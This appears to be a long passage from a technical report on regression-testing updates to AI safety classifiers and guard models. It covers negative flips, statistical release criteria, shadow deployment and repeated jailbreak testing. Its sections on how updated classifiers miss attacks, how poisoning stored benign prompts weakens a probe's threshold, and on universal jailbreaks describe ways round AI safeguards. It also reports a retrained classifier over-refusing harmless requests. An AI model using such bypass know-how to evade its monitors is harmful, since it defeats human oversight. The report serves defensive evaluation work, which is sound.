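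Testing on stored prompts can also miss flips. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, where the new version fails on manipulated inputs that the old one withstood. Both versions might catch the original prompt, while a reworded copy gets past only the new one.

Tests of guard models usually report totals, but these still set a minimum for the number of flips. If recall falls by 20 points on the same test set, at least 20% of the harmful items must have flipped. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-Guard*, ran successive versions of Meta's Llama Guard on the same prompts, which they had generated from published safety policies. Recall moved in different directions in different areas:

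| Test area | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging on social media | 36.3% | 49.4% | 54.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 86.2% | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| Code generation | 36.0% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| European privacy law (GDPR) | 60.2% | 24.5% | 3.4% |

Llama Guard 4 misses at least 57% of the harmful privacy prompts in the test, even though Llama Guard 2 caught those same prompts. Yet on a set of Instagram risks, the average F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct) rose from 0.294 for the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 for the fourth. A customer who read only that average would have expected an upgrade to improve protection everywhere.

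Retraining alone may not explain these losses. Meta also changed the underlying language model and the set of harm categories between versions. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) lists six categories for the first Llama Guard and 13 for the third. Some of the privacy prompts may therefore have fallen outside what the later versions were supposed to flag.

### Forgetting and shifted scores

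In the worst case, fine-tuning damages the classifier's general ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. IBM's Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before the update and none afterward, while WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, went from seven to one. When they added a training penalty that protects the internal features separating harmful from harmless text, Granite Guardian refused 15.

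This update is harsher than most developers would make, because it trained the models on general instructions and answers instead of labeled safety examples. Afterward, Granite Guardian's answers were incoherent. Even a basic check would reveal this, but until someone ran one, a system that treats an unreadable verdict as "safe" would have let everything through.

With better training data, forgetting can be slight. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learns from each new kind of jailbreak through small updates. After the last update, its median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, with a range of 85% to 86% across the attacks. This is good evidence against a general collapse, though F1 could stay stable even if some verdicts changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

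Retraining can also make a classifier too strict. *Membrane* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on a small set of recent attacks made it block almost all the attacks in the test. But its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look suspicious, rose from 18.7% to 85.1%. A developer would probably have to loosen such a classifier soon after release, so its attack results would apply to a configuration that few users encountered.

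Retraining can shift a classifier's calibration, which changes the effect of a given threshold, even if the ranking of requests stays the same. Suppose the invented classifier from earlier comes back from retraining with every score 0.5 lower. Harmful requests still outscore benign ones as often as before. But if the developer keeps the threshold at 2.0, the result is the same as raising it to 2.5 on the old version, and the miss rate rises from 2.28% to 6.68%. The usual remedy is to choose a new threshold after each retraining, for example one that flags a fixed share of benign traffic. That holds the false positive rate steady, but recall can still change, so the developer has to measure it again.

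### A guardrail that retrains every round

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrains its production guardrail, a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters, whenever staff confirm a new threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the largely automated process, which the company has used since April 2026.

Each round starts with a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. Language models use these to write about 4,000 harmful and benign training samples. The deployed guardrail then classifies the samples, and the system keeps all those it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some of the easy ones. The system then trains a new version from the base model on the samples kept from all rounds so far. Starting from the base model makes it easy to discard a bad round, and including the earlier samples helps the new version keep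 detecting old threats.

The decision to deploy depends on F1. With precision P (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Ming and colleagues multiply this by 100 and apply these rules:

- If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new training data and tries again.
- If it scores at least 95 and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat, the system deploys it.
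- Otherwise, a repair stage uses reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data, with a heavier penalty for misses than for false positives, and the new version takes the tests again.

After a second failure, the threat goes to the company's staff.

Over six rounds, every new version scored above 95 on the threat that had prompted it. On false claims about which country a place belongs to, for example, the score rose from 22 to 99. A round took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the old manual process. In the first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats and failed on one, an attack in a language with little training data. From one deployed version to the next, the guardrail's score on each threat it had already learned fell by less than one point, if at all. By the end, its scores had risen on five of six general benchmarks and fallen by 0.24 points on the sixth.

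The repair stage contributed to that stability. In the fifth round, which dealt with role-play attacks, the retrained version lost between 1.5 and 2.0 points on each of the four earlier threats, even though it had all their data to train on. Repair brought each score back to within half a point of its previous level or above it. But the system ran the repair only because the role-play score was 93.5. If that score had been 95, the rules would have allowed the system to deploy the retrained version with all four losses.

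The repair also lowered the guardrail's score on the sixth threat, which hides harmful requests in mathematical notation, from 73 to 69. That threat had not yet come up, and a regression check on known threats can't detect such a loss.

A five-point allowance is also large. If one version makes no errors on a threat and the next misses 9.5% of the harmful prompts, F1 falls from 100 to 95 and the update passes. Each round compares the new version only with the previous one, so repeated small losses could add up, although they haven't so far.

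F1 also combines two different kinds of failure, missing harmful prompts and flagging benign ones. The starting version scored 84 on role-play prompts because it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the benign ones. It scored 52 on requests for help with gambling, mainly because it caught only 43% of them. A developer judging safeguard evidence therefore needs recall, the share of harmful prompts caught, reported separately.

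The hypothetical update with 30 negative flips would easily pass Sangfor's test if false positives stayed the same, because F1 would rise. Ming and colleagues don't report flips, and they retrain from the base model on old and new data, which is the method the 2023 paper on backward compatibility warns about. Their results show that the guardrail has kept its overall performance on known threats while updating very quickly, but not that each version blocks the same prompts as the one before.

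### When the definition of harmful changes

A policy update can lower protection, as the earlier assessment measured it, without adding a single error. Suppose 1,000 test prompts are harmful under the old policy, and a new policy permits 300 of them. The developer retrains the classifier to match and scores both versions against both policies:

| | Old version blocks | New version blocks |
|---|---|---|
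| 700 prompts harmful under both policies | 665 | 665 |
| 300 prompts harmful only under the old policy | 285 | 15 |
| Recall under the old policy | 95% | 68% |
| Recall under the new policy | 95% | 95% |

The system now lets through 270 more of the prompts that the earlier assessment counted as harmful. Recall doesn't show this change if the developer reports each version against the policy in force at the time, because it is 95% both times. Letting those prompts through also improves the false positive figures, because under the new policy the old version was wrong to block them.

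Answering those prompts may be the right decision, as when Anthropic exempted benign biology work in August. But if the earlier safety claim relied on blocking those 300 prompts, the developer now needs to argue separately that answering them adds little risk, because recall under the new policy doesn't measure that risk.

The table also assumes that the new version blocks as many clearly harmful prompts as the old one. In practice, training a classifier to permit one kind of request may lower its scores for similar requests that are still prohibited. Harmful prompts close to the new boundary are therefore the most worth testing.

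A broader policy moves the scores in the opposite direction. If the developer adds 200 prompts from a new category to the test set and the old version catches none of them, its recall falls from 95% to 79%, even though it still blocks the same prompts as before. Some of Sangfor's starting scores were low for this reason, since the company had never trained the guardrail to flag help with gambling.

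To score one version against two policies, the developer needs two sets of labels for the same prompts. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails that screen images, derives its labels by applying executable rules to detailed attributes recorded for each image, so a new rule produces new labels without anyone reviewing the images again. It then tests whether a guardrail changes its decision on the same image when the policy changes. Earlier image benchmarks generally used one policy, so a guardrail could do well on them by memorizing it.

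Staff update the production system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) mainly by editing a written list of permitted and prohibited intents. An edit might also change decisions it wasn't meant to affect. The developers therefore propose edits using one pool of examples and decide whether to accept them using others, which include attacks and samples from real traffic. They keep each group of related conversations or variants of the same attack in a single pool, so an edit can't pass merely because it fits examples its writers have already seen.

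### An unchanged classifier on a changed model

An update to the main model can change a probe's scores even if the probe's weights stay the same. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report an example in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and used two small Qwen language models to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model much like a probe, to detect toxicity from the embeddings. Then they froze the classifier and shifted the embeddings of the test comments by increasing amounts to imitate model updates.

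They measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing, after a shift they describe as about 2% of the embedding's length. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. A developer monitoring only confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

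The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline figure suggests. Sahoo and colleagues simulated the shifts instead of updating a model, and they tested logistic regression on comment toxicity, which is very different from a production classifier for weapons or hacking. The shift was also much larger than the turn of about 1 degree they equate it with. Their formula adds random noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. That is enough to turn an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

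The paper also reports a similar collapse when every embedding moves by the same small amount in the same direction. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. For a linear classifier, such a move adds nearly the same number to every score, which should leave the ranking, and so the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged.

Tests on real updates give more mixed results. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and kept the probes fixed while the models were updated. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered ROC-AUC by 5 points or more in at most 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. In a smaller check, probes that Duan retrained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss. The activations usually still contained the information, but in a slightly different direction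 from the one the old probe used.

ROC-AUC can also miss a failure because it doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe to flag 1% of benign prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed while they replaced the underlying model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, which used 16 public model updates, the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.6 points, and Duan's criteria would not have marked any of these probes as out of date.

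The most worrying case was an update of the open model Mistral 7B Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its ROC-AUC fell only from 97.8% to 97.3%. False positives fell to about a twentieth of their former rate, so users would have complained less even though the probe now missed most harmful prompts. As in the invented retraining example, this happened because the scores shifted while the threshold stayed the same.

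Developers who retrain their probes for every new model avoid this failure. It is a greater risk for a company that fine-tunes an open model, or switches to a newer release, but keeps its old probe.

Shire and Kim also tested a repair that needs no new labels. They ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold so that the probe again flagged 1% of them. This returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. However, an attacker who can tamper with the stored prompts can weaken the probe. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so adding ten harmful prompts with very high scores can raise it sharply. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A developer that resets thresholds automatically therefore has to protect the benign prompts as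 carefully as the classifier.

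## Regression testing a classifier update before release

A regression test repeats earlier tests on a new version of a system to find what has become worse. For a safety classifier, the developer runs the old version and the candidate on the same items and looks at where their decisions differ. The developer can't count on knowing in advance which prompts to check. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict which answers would go wrong after updates to open language models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its word probabilities had shifted. The best signal varied with the task and the update.

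The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the deployed version and the candidate.
2. Assemble the test sets and write down the pass criteria.
3. Run both versions on the same items.
4. Examine the flips.
5. Apply the criteria.
6. Run the candidate in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic without acting on it.
7. Release it in stages, with the old version ready to return.

Freezing a version means storing its whole configuration so that it doesn't change during the test. Customers of a moderation endpoint can do this only if the provider offers fixed snapshots. Otherwise, they can at least keep a dated record of the scores the endpoint gives to their test items.

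Some guard models also generate text partly at random, so one version may give different verdicts for the same input. Sheng and Lu avoided this by always taking the most probable next token. A developer whose live classifier uses random sampling can run the old version twice and count the differing verdicts to estimate how many would flip without an update.

### What goes into the test sets

Different failures show up on different material, so the developer needs several sets:

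- Settled cases, harmful and harmless, on which reviewers agree. A new failure here usually means that something has broken.
- Past successful attacks from red-teaming, bounties and production logs. Attacks on retired versions belong here too.
- Borderline cases from both sides of the policy line, such as scanning a public server and breaking into it. Decisions on these are the most likely to move. Even a minor change in a policy's wording can alter a language model's verdict on the same content, according to *Case as Judge* (2026).
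- Benign traffic, sampled at random from recent use.
- A held-out set drawn from all these sources, which nobody uses for training, for choosing thresholds or for deciding what to fix.

The attack set needs altered copies of each prompt as well as the originals. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that makes such copies by fixed rules, for example by adding spaces or typos. The tool stores them with a hash, a digital fingerprint, so that testers can show that every classifier version faced the same test. For prompts that both versions classify correctly in their original form, it measures how often each version's decision stays the same after the alteration.

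In one test, retraining a small text classifier raised its accuracy on the original inputs from 46% to 73%. But on the 7,513 items that both versions got right, the share of decisions that stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. A test on the original inputs alone would have shown only the improvement. This classifier judged how pairs of sentences relate, not whether prompts were harmful, but adding spaces is also one of the easiest things an attacker can try.

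The benign set has to be large. If a classifier flags 0.1% of benign requests, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten flags, too few to tell whether the rate has risen by half. The labels also have to be very accurate. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, point out that the data is unworkable if the labeling error is higher than the developer's target false positive rate. If 0.5% of the "benign" set is really harmful, even a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%.

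### Reading the flips

In the earlier example of 1,000 harmful prompts, the new version missed 30 that the old one had caught, and caught 40 new ones. Reviewers can read the 30 missed prompts in an afternoon and look for a shared trick. A few may turn out to be harmless prompts that were mislabeled, which the new version was right not to flag. Others may have scored just below the threshold.

The developer can respond by adding training examples or keeping the old version running for the affected category. It can also retrain the candidate to agree with the old version wherever the old version was right. *Positive-Congruent Training* did this for image classifiers by giving extra weight to examples the old model had classified correctly.

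Any of these repairs produces a new candidate, and the developer has to rerun the whole test on it. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, let AI agents write new rules for themselves after a failure, then replayed old sessions to see what each rule did. Based on the replays, they rejected 383 rules, of which 211 had fixed the original failure but made something worse that used to work, even though they replayed at most two protected sessions per round. Their rules were instructions to agents, not classifiers, so the proportion may not carry over. But a developer that tests only the bypass it set out to close would accept every update that closes the bypass and makes the classifier worse elsewhere.

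### Setting the pass criteria

In a non-inferiority test, the developer chooses a margin beforehand and passes the candidate only if the data make it unlikely that the candidate is worse than the old version by more than that margin. Let b be the number of prompts lost, c the number gained and n the size of the test set. Then

change in recall = (c − b) / n = (40 − 30) / 1,000 = +1.0 point

standard error = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n = √69.9 / 1,000 ≈ 0.84 points

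The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.6 to +2.6 points. With a margin of one point, the candidate passes, because −0.6 is above −1. The interval includes zero, so the developer can't conclude that recall has improved. If losses and gains were equally likely, a gap of ten or more between them would arise by chance about 28% of the time.

The 930 prompts on which the versions agree add nothing to the difference, so the width of the interval depends mainly on the number of flips. If the candidate had lost 5 prompts and gained 15, recall would have risen by the same one point, but the interval would run from +0.1 to +1.9. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two recall figures alone.

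With 1,000 prompts and about 70 flips, a candidate exactly as good as the old version would pass the test only about 22% of the time. The developer would need around 5,500 prompts to raise that to 80%. Widening the margin requires fewer prompts, but it may let through a candidate that misses many more of the prompts it should catch. Losing one percentage point of recall increases misses by a fifth at 95% recall and doubles them at 99%. For a classifier with very high recall, it is therefore better to set the margin as a proportion of the misses.

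*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which users write the pass conditions before testing starts. A condition can combine the accuracy of the new version, the accuracy of the old one and the share of decisions that differ between them. For instance, a user might allow at most 10% of decisions to change, and can check this without labels.

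Release criteria should be set before anyone sees the test results, because people who have seen them can argue for whichever rule suits them. In *Persona Guardrail*, adding a list of blocked intents to the list of permitted ones led the guardrail to catch 27 more of 996 prohibited messages but wrongly block 46 more of 1,004 permitted ones. This change would pass a rule based on recall but might well fail one that limits false positives.

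### A loss hidden in one category

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 prompts belong to one category of harm and that the flips fall like this:

| | Prompts | Old version caught | New version caught | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 100 | 95 | 77 | 18 | 0 |
| Everything else | 900 | 855 | 883 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 960 | 30 | 40 |

The bottom row is the same as before, so the candidate still passes the overall test. But the miss rate in the first category has risen from 5% to 23%. The interval for that 18-point increase runs from about 10 to 26 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement in the other categories does not protect against an attacker interested in this one.

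The developer therefore needs a limit for each category as well as for the total. It can't reuse the one-point margin because, at the same rate of flips, a category of 100 prompts gives an interval of about five points either way. Narrowing that to one point would take about 2,700 prompts. As a compromise, the developer can set looser limits for small categories and collect more prompts where a miss would do the most damage.

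With many categories, some will also fail by chance. If each of 20 independent categories has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will fail 64% of the time even if nothing has changed. The developer can respond to a failure by testing that category once more on new prompts, provided it wrote this into the criteria and doesn't keep retesting until the candidate passes.

### When the new version misses nothing

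Suppose the candidate catches all 300 attacks in a set. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)^300, which falls below 5% once p is above about 1%. In general, with no misses in n items, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This works only if the prompts are independent and resemble future attacks. If 300 prompts are made by rewording ten jailbreaks, and the results for different wordings of the same jailbreak have a correlation of 0.5, the set provides about as much information as 19 independent prompts, and the upper limit is around 15%.

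Attackers also don't choose prompts at random, and they adapt to what gets blocked. Persona Guardrail caught 97% of adversarial messages on its stored benchmark. When its developers gave attacking models the exact list of permitted intents and several turns to try again, it blocked a little over 85% of attacks by the most capable model. The rule of three is a good check on a stored set, but the limit it gives shouldn't appear in a safety case as the miss rate against attackers.

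### How repeated use wears out a test set

When a candidate fails, the developer retrains it and tests it again on the same items. After enough rounds, the version that passes may fit those prompts better than it fits any others. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this adaptive overfitting. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a group that includes staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, warn in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) that developers can inadvertently build chance patterns from the test data into their next model.

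Even a single pass or fail leaks some information. Renggli and colleagues calculate how large a test set must be to allow for this. Suppose a developer wants to measure accuracy to within 5 points, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. One test requires about 1,800 labeled items. If the developer learns the result of each test before building the next version, 32 tests on the same set require

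n = ln(2^32 / 0.0001) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 6,279

The term 2^32 counts every sequence of passes and fails that the developer might respond to. For a precision of one point, n rises to about 157,000. When a set has been used for its planned number of tests, their system signals that a new one is needed. The developers can then use the old set to build new versions.

Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, observed the problem in an experiment on AI systems that run statistical tests. A language model proposed ten updates in a row, and a check was meant to stop any version that reported false findings more than 5% of the time. When the check reused the same stored cases each round, 4 of 20 runs deployed a version above that limit. In a second experiment, no run did, because the bad updates all happened to fail on stored cases.

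Even with new data for each test, the chance of wrongly approving at least one update grows with the number of candidates tested. Under the one-point margin above, a candidate that is exactly one point worse passes about 2.5% of the time. If a developer tries 30 such candidates, each on new data, the chance that at least one passes is 53%. To keep the total risk bounded over any number of updates, Sun and colleagues reduce the permitted risk of a wrong approval in proportion to 1/r² for update number r. They also freeze each update before generating its test data. In their two experiments with this method, they deployed no version above the limit.

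Safety teams will find it easier to follow the same order of work than to get as much data. Sun and colleagues could simulate as many cases as they needed and knew the right answer to each. New benign traffic arrives every day, but skilled people may need days to find one new successful attack.

A team that gets only a pass or fail also can't read the flips. A sensible arrangement is to let the team read every flip in the working sets but tell it only whether the update passed on the held-out set. Once the held-out set has been used for its planned number of tests, the team can read it, and someone outside the team has to assemble a new one.

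### Small losses over many updates

As with Sangfor's guardrail, small losses can add up when a developer compares each version only with the one before. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Their rule allowed a new version to be up to five points worse on either recall or specificity (the share of benign cases it leaves alone) if it improved on the other.

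In one simulation, each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the next version did the reverse, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When each candidate had to satisfy the approval rule only against the latest approved version, the software ended up significantly worse on both measures than when it started. Requiring candidates to satisfy the rule against all earlier approved versions limited this decline. In another simulation, comparing candidates only with the original version worked badly because a new version could lose all the improvement made since the original and still pass.

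The stricter rule slows good updates. When the proposed versions were improving quickly, one form of it ended with software about four points worse than the lenient rule did. For classifiers that guard against severe harm, that loss is probably acceptable. Sangfor could guard against bio-creep by also comparing each new guardrail's score on each threat with the best earlier score.

### Shadow mode and staged release

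Shadow mode can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a test set. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that treats repeated boilerplate as a sign of made-up text. On its first run with live data, it raised an alarm over a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeat. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before it could affect any results, and the monitor raised no alarms in the 26-day trial that followed. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of updates to robot-like agents, isolated tests caught 60% of the detected faults and shadow deployment caught the other 40%.

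The old and new versions should score the same requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% flag rate from their month-long shadow deployment with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for an earlier generation of classifiers. The two figures come from different periods, so changes in traffic may explain part of the drop.

If the live classifier and the candidate both score every request, reviewers need to label only the requests on which the two disagree to estimate how much better or worse the candidate is. There may be a few hundred of these in a million requests. This doesn't measure recall, because both classifiers may be missing the same attacks. The comparison is also incomplete for requests that the live classifier blocks, because the main model never finishes answering them and the candidate has less to score.

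For the next stage, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed system for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if quality drops. With a safety classifier, this trial would reveal false positives, because blocked users complain, but very few misses. In the invented example of 10,000 requests a day, a 5% share contains five harmful requests. A classifier whose miss rate had risen to 23% would let through about one of them, and the person who sent it is unlikely to report it.

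*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic can also shift while the comparison is running, so the developer should compare the two groups over the same hours. The developer should also assign each account, rather than each request, to one version. If requests were assigned individually and each had a 5% chance of reaching a weaker candidate, an attacker who sent the same prompt 20 times would have a 64% chance of reaching it at least once.

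Rolling back an update is not always safe. If the update closed a known bypass, restoring the old version reopens it. An old probe may also no longer work if the main model has changed since. So before release, the developer should test the exact configuration it plans to return to.

### Three test pools at Uber

Uber uses Persona Guardrail to keep its customer-facing AI agents to their intended tasks. Uber employees both built the system and produced the reported results. To update an agent's intent list, staff edit a copy and freeze it as a snapshot. Before release, the snapshot must meet fixed thresholds on three pools: a golden set of unambiguous cases, an adversarial set of jailbreaks and difficult boundary cases, and a sample of production traffic.

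After an independent human review, the candidate scores a sample of live traffic as a shadow policy, and staff examine its disagreements with the active policy. It then enforces decisions on a limited share of traffic before becoming active for all of it. The same snapshot goes through every stage, and staff can restore the previous snapshot if something goes wrong.

For unlabeled production messages, a stronger model judges what the guardrail should have done, without seeing the guardrail's decision. Reviewers then settle the cases where the two decisions differ. They also review a sample of the cases where the decisions match, because checking only the differences would miss errors that both models make.

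In production, Uber reports wrongly blocking fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and wrongly allowing fewer than 2% of prohibited ones, but gives no sample sizes. There is more detail on a benchmark test of two successive edits to the list of permitted intents. The developers divided the benchmark into three parts and scored each version on a part that had not influenced it:

| Version | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
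|---|---|---|
| Original list, first part | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| First revision, second part | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Second revision, third part | 2.7% | 3.9% |

Testing each version on a different part of the data guards against overfitting, but it means the comparison isn't paired. With roughly 330 prohibited messages in each part, the drop in wrongly allowed messages from the first version to the second is too large to plausibly be luck. The drop from the second to the third could be luck, since its 95% interval runs from a rise of about 0.5 points to a fall of 5.3. Running all three versions on the third part, which had influenced none of them, would have given a clearer answer from the same data.

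### Versions side by side at Cisco

Swanda and colleagues work at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and describe the platform Cisco uses to update its guardrails. The team never edits a released version. It deploys each new version next to the old one, and customers move across gradually. Rollback is simple because the old version is still running. The authors chose this design because security vendors have repeatedly broken their customers' systems with updates that caused many false positives.

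Cisco makes urgent fixes with signatures, which are text patterns that match a known attack. It can release these quickly because their effects are easy to predict, while new models take days to weeks. Before releasing a new version, the team tests it on a curated set of prompts, and threat analysts and the model's owners review where it differs from the current one. The team then fixes any systematic errors, runs the new version in shadow mode, and starts moving customers to it. The decision to go ahead depends on changes in the false positive rate, recall and flag rate.

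The team may write new signatures to correct errors found on the curated prompts, which makes those prompts less useful for judging the corrected version. A held-out set of prompts would solve this. Some customers also don't share their prompts, so the team has to rely on synthetic or previously captured ones to estimate how the flag rate will change.

Swanda and colleagues say that deployment has validated the platform, but they give no error rates or counts of rollbacks or regressions caught, so their description is useful as a design but does not show that the design works. When versions run side by side, a safety result also covers only the customers on the version tested. Customers who have not yet moved to the update are still exposed to whatever it was meant to fix.

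## Repeating adversarial testing after an update

A regression test replays stored attacks, so it can't show what an attacker would try next. After an update, developers also need adversarial testing, in which people or programs adapt their attacks to what the classifier blocks. This takes far longer than a regression test, and a developer that updates often can't repeat all of it each time.

### Claims about effort

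Developers often describe the strength of their safeguards by the effort spent attacking them, such as thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues measure effort with a curve for each tester that plots the number of harmful requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. An answer scores 1 if it is as helpful as the unguarded model's, and less if it is vaguer. Replaying earlier attacks can't produce this curve, because nobody spends time looking for a way past the safeguards.

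Suppose the old version of a classifier blocks 190 of 200 stored attacks and the new version blocks all 200. A skilled tester who needed 60 hours to find a universal jailbreak for the old version might still find one for the new version in six hours. Retraining may have fixed every known weakness but introduced one that is easier to exploit and that the stored attacks don't cover.

Figures for the effort needed to jailbreak a model also apply to only one category of misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A developer that retrains its cyber classifier therefore can't rely on the hours testers spent on biological misuse.

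A claim about how much effort a jailbreak takes can become outdated even if the classifier hasn't been updated. By February 2026, Cunningham and colleagues' bug bounty had logged about 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak. That month, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, announced an automated attack. *Updates on AISI's work* describes it as generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 1,700 hours were still an accurate record of what the bounty's testers had tried, but a poor guide to how long someone with the new tool would need. To compare two classifier versions, a developer should therefore attack both with current tools rather than compare a new result with an old one.

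### Four ways to test again

The last column of this table is a rough guide, not an established standard:

| Method | Main cost | What it can show | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay known attacks | Minutes or hours of computing | Whether an old hole has reopened | The update only lowers a threshold |
| Run an automated attacker on both versions | Computing, from tens of dollars to many thousands | Whether the new version is easier for that attacker | Routine retraining with the same design and policy |
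| Commission a time-limited expert test | Skilled people for days or weeks | New kinds of attack, or a large fall in effort | A redesign or new policy, if the hours match the claim |
| Keep a bug bounty open | Rewards, and staff to judge reports | Holes that a small team would miss | After release, alongside another method |

An automated comparison needs the same attacker, harmful goals and budget for both versions. The attacker should start afresh on each, because a program tuned on the old version has an advantage there. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, compares four companies' models under identical conditions and reports the cost of attacks in dollars. The testers broke two models for under $300, one of them for $24 in its weakest domain. They found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6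 Sol. A developer could use the same approach to compare two versions of one classifier.

Detecting a change in an attacker's success rate after an update would take many runs. If the attacker succeeds in 5 of 50 runs on the old version and 10 of 50 on the new one, the 95% interval for the change extends from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of 24, so the doubling could be due to chance. With 200 runs on each version and the same success rates, the interval would be a rise of about 3 to 17 points. Few developers could afford hundreds of tests by human experts, but they can run an automated attack that many times overnight.

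The developer can also give the program old attacks that almost worked. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Old attacks that nearly succeeded may therefore be more useful as starting points for new attacks than as prompts to replay.

Expert tests are harder to repeat at the original scale. If testers find nothing in H hours and discoveries come at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 3/H discoveries per hour (the rule of three). That limit is one discovery per 1,000 hours after a 3,000-hour test and about one per 13 hours after a 40-hour test. A 40-hour test that finds nothing therefore makes a severe loss of protection unlikely, but the new version could still be far weaker than the old one.

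The bounty in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards report paid $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. By the report's calculation, the top reward comes to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours. At that rate, testing each version for 40 hours would cost about $21,000, and testing it for 3,000 hours would cost about $1.6 million.

In practice, discoveries don't come at a constant rate. Nobody in Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge succeeded in less than an estimated 33 hours, so four people with ten hours each might well find nothing in a version that one of them could defeat in 40 hours. It is probably better to give one or two people most of the hours, and to tell them what the update changed so they can concentrate on that.

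A bounty that stays open across versions brings in more people, but a month with few or no reports is hard to interpret because the new classifier may be strong or participants may have lost interest. The developer should record which version each person attacked and for how long. If participants put in 300 hours a week and the classifier changes weekly, each version gets only 300 hours of testing. Anthropic's plan also includes counting active participants and watching black markets, in case a jailbreak sells for more than the bounty pays.

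### Comparing effort across versions

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The two systems probably differed in much more than their classifiers, and one search on each can't show how much search times vary. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, and the second search took longer even though the testers had six more months of experience.

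Experience makes smaller differences much harder to read. Suppose a new version really takes twice as much effort to break as the old one, and that testers work twice as fast the second time. Two equally skilled teams test the versions in opposite orders:

| | First test | Second test | New time ÷ old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | Old version: 40 hours | New version: 40 hours | 1 |
| Team B | New version: 80 hours | Old version: 20 hours | 4 |

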